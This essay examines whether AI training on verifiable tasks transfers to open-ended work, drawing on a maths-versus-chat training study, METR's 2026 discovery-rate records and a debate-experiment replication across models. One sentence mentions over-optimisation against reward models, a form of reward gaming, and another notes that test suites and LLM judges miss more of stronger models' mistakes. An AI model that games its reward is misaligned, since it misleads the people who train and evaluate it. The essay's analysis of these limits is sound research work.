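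Training a language model on mathematics problems with an answer key made it much better at conversation. Its gain on Arena-Hard was 71% as large as the gain from training on chat directly, and its gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 45% as large. This is the clearest controlled evidence that gains on checkable tasks can spread to open-ended ones.

This kind of training seems unable to produce the rest of the improvement. Other researchers trained General-Reasoner-4B from the same starting model on 230,000 questions with known answers, and it scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues' model reached 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with 1,000 chat prompts and a quarter of the training steps used in the table's runs. These results do not fit a fixed exchange rate of three to ten examples, as in Pfau's guess, because General-Reasoner still scored slightly lower with 230 times as many examples.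 They fit Ord's expectation of a lower ceiling much better, although General-Reasoner's developers used a different training method.

The size of the transfer is uncertain. The starting model had learned only to continue text, so part of its gain on chat prompts may have come from learning to give a proper answer at all. Yin and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation for MATH-500 by showing that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, but they did no such analysis for chat. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also ranked the chat-trained model above those trained with answer keys. It did not score the starting model, so its rankings confirm the gap between the methods but not the gain from mathematics training.

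The results are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the verifier's law. Chat training with a reward model, which was never given a correct answer, raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as training on mathematics with an answer key. Within mathematics, the key helped noticeably only on the hardest competition problems, where the score was 14.3% with the key and 11.7% with the reward model. In programming, the two methods scored about the same on HumanEval, but on MBPP the key led to 61.1% and the reward model to 56.4%. Training with a fuzzy verifier can therefore improve checkable skills too, at least over 60 training steps. Longer training might have led to the over-optimisation seen in other experiments with reward models.

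Yin and colleagues tested single chat replies. Chat is an unusually favourable kind of open-ended work because people have supplied huge numbers of preferences between answers, and a reader can often tell within a minute which of two is better. Nobody has run the same comparison for research, where a person may need days to judge one result.

### Discovery rates in 2026

If verifiability determined where AI makes progress, discoveries should have sped up in every field where results are easy to check. METR's August 2026 note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, examined records of public discoveries in three areas to see whether they had come faster since January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

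Reports of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) rose most sharply.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Counted up to | 2026 reports that credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 26 |

The company VulnCheck found that reports of flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by 10%. This gap may shrink, because attacks often come months after a report. It may also mean that many of the new reports concern minor flaws.

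In mathematics, METR saw some acceleration but found it hard to measure. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, for which Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample. Solutions to Erdős's problems also came faster, but METR could not date them reliably, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for unknown reasons. The number of combinatorics papers posted each month on the arXiv preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, though paper counts measure activity more than discovery.

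METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, meaning work to make algorithms faster or better. It followed seven records:

- the time needed to train a small language model (nanoGPT) to a fixed standard
- the time needed to train an image classifier on a data set called CIFAR-10
- the strength of the chess engine Stockfish
- the speed of Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems
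- the best known solutions to a public library of such problems (MIPLIB)
- the smallest compressed version of a large extract from Wikipedia
- the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger

Most of these are close to ideal by Wei's criteria. A third party measures Stockfish, for instance, by playing each new version 20,000 times against a fixed opponent. The engine has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in that rate. Only one change to its code is credited to a language model, and it made the engine 0.6% faster. AI has contributed to the nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 records, including a 23% cut in the CIFAR-10 time, but people have made gains of that size before.

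Some of the entries are now out of date. METR listed the matrix multiplication exponent as showing no acceleration, because six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined. In November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). METR's entries for Hilbert's problems, Smale's problems and the Millennium Prize Problems are also out of date, because all three lists include the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November.

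Lowering the exponent always required a proof, so the exponent arguably belonged with mathematics, and its sudden fall strengthens the evidence of acceleration there. Two more of the optimisation records could hardly have shown a change by August, because Gurobi's latest figure dates from 2025 and the compression record had not moved since 2023. The four remaining informative records are weak evidence that AI has not sped up optimisation, but they are enough to show that easy checking does not guarantee a visible acceleration.

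METR offers four possible explanations for the differences between areas:

- People may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone announced up to $100 million in free model use for that purpose.
- Some kinds of discovery may be harder for language models, because of the nature of the problems or because developers trained less on them.
- Companies may keep their discoveries secret.
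- The records may be better in some areas than in others, and poor records make an acceleration harder to see.

Companies might plausibly keep methods of training AI secret, because they are commercially valuable. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both announced efficiency gains that their own AI tools found, and Anthropic limits how far one of its public models will help with such work. Secrecy and limits like this could affect the nanoGPT record, but they are a poor explanation for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that anyone can try to improve.

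Room for improvement may matter more. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude clearly became much better at optimisation, but Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Experts have tuned the chess engine Stockfish for over a decade, so the same skill would produce much smaller gains there. Old software that nobody has searched thoroughly may contain many flaws that a competent search would find.

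All three areas have fairly reliable checks, so the records cannot show whether open-ended fields are falling behind. METR observes that most science has no single number to plot, and that physicists, chemists and biologists judge each other's work mainly in qualitative terms.

### Tasks that look unverifiable because attempts are poor

Some people suspect that open-ended skills are improving unnoticed because the results are not yet good enough to use. To test this, one researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows, and one of them argues for a false answer. They take turns revealing single pixels to a judge, up to six in total. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt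 met.

Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the experiment, and all three by GPT-5.6 succeeded. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, years earlier, though the ability seems to appear suddenly if attempts are judged only by success or failure. The researcher concludes that in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to train on, because the attempts were so bad that a verifier would have found little difference between them. Tasks that seem unverifiable today might likewise become checkable as attempts improve.

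The point about hidden progress is convincing, because steady improvement on each requirement can look like a sudden jump in overall success. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with probability 0.8, it meets all of them only 4% of the time. At 0.9 the figure is 23%, and at 0.98 it is 75%.

There is also better evidence that poor attempts can make a task untrainable. Lu and colleagues' smallest models had an exact verifier and still did not learn to reason, apparently because they so rarely succeeded. In their training, a model makes 32 attempts at each problem and learns from the differences in reward. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would solve only about 3% of problems at least once, compared with about 97% for a model that succeeds once in ten. A verifier that is useless for training a weak model can therefore become useful when the model is stronger.

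The debate experiment gives much less support to the claim about unverifiable tasks. Its 14 requirements already separated better attempts from worse ones at the time of GPT-3.5, so anyone with the list could have checked attempts from the start. The researcher could write that list because the original paper says what a correct version must do. The task is also mostly code, and since the paper dates from 2018, later models may have been trained on other people's versions of it.

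There is no such list for a new research question. Experts might agree that a paper should use realistic data and cite earlier work, but much of their judgment depends on whether the question was worth asking, and they often disagree about that. Better attempts could be easier to judge, because reviewers would no longer spend their time on obvious flaws, or harder, because subtle flaws would replace obvious ones. Test suites and an LLM judge have both missed a larger share of the mistakes made by stronger models than of those made by weaker ones.

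A trend towards a standard also doesn't show that models will reach it. In Yin and colleagues' results on conversation, mathematics training brought rapid improvement but appeared to reach a limit well below what direct training achieved. To find out whether models' research is still improving or levelling off, someone could give successive models the same open question and have experts rate the papers on several separate qualities, without knowing which model wrote which. Published expert reviews of AI-written research mostly cover one or two models per question, which is too few to show a trend.
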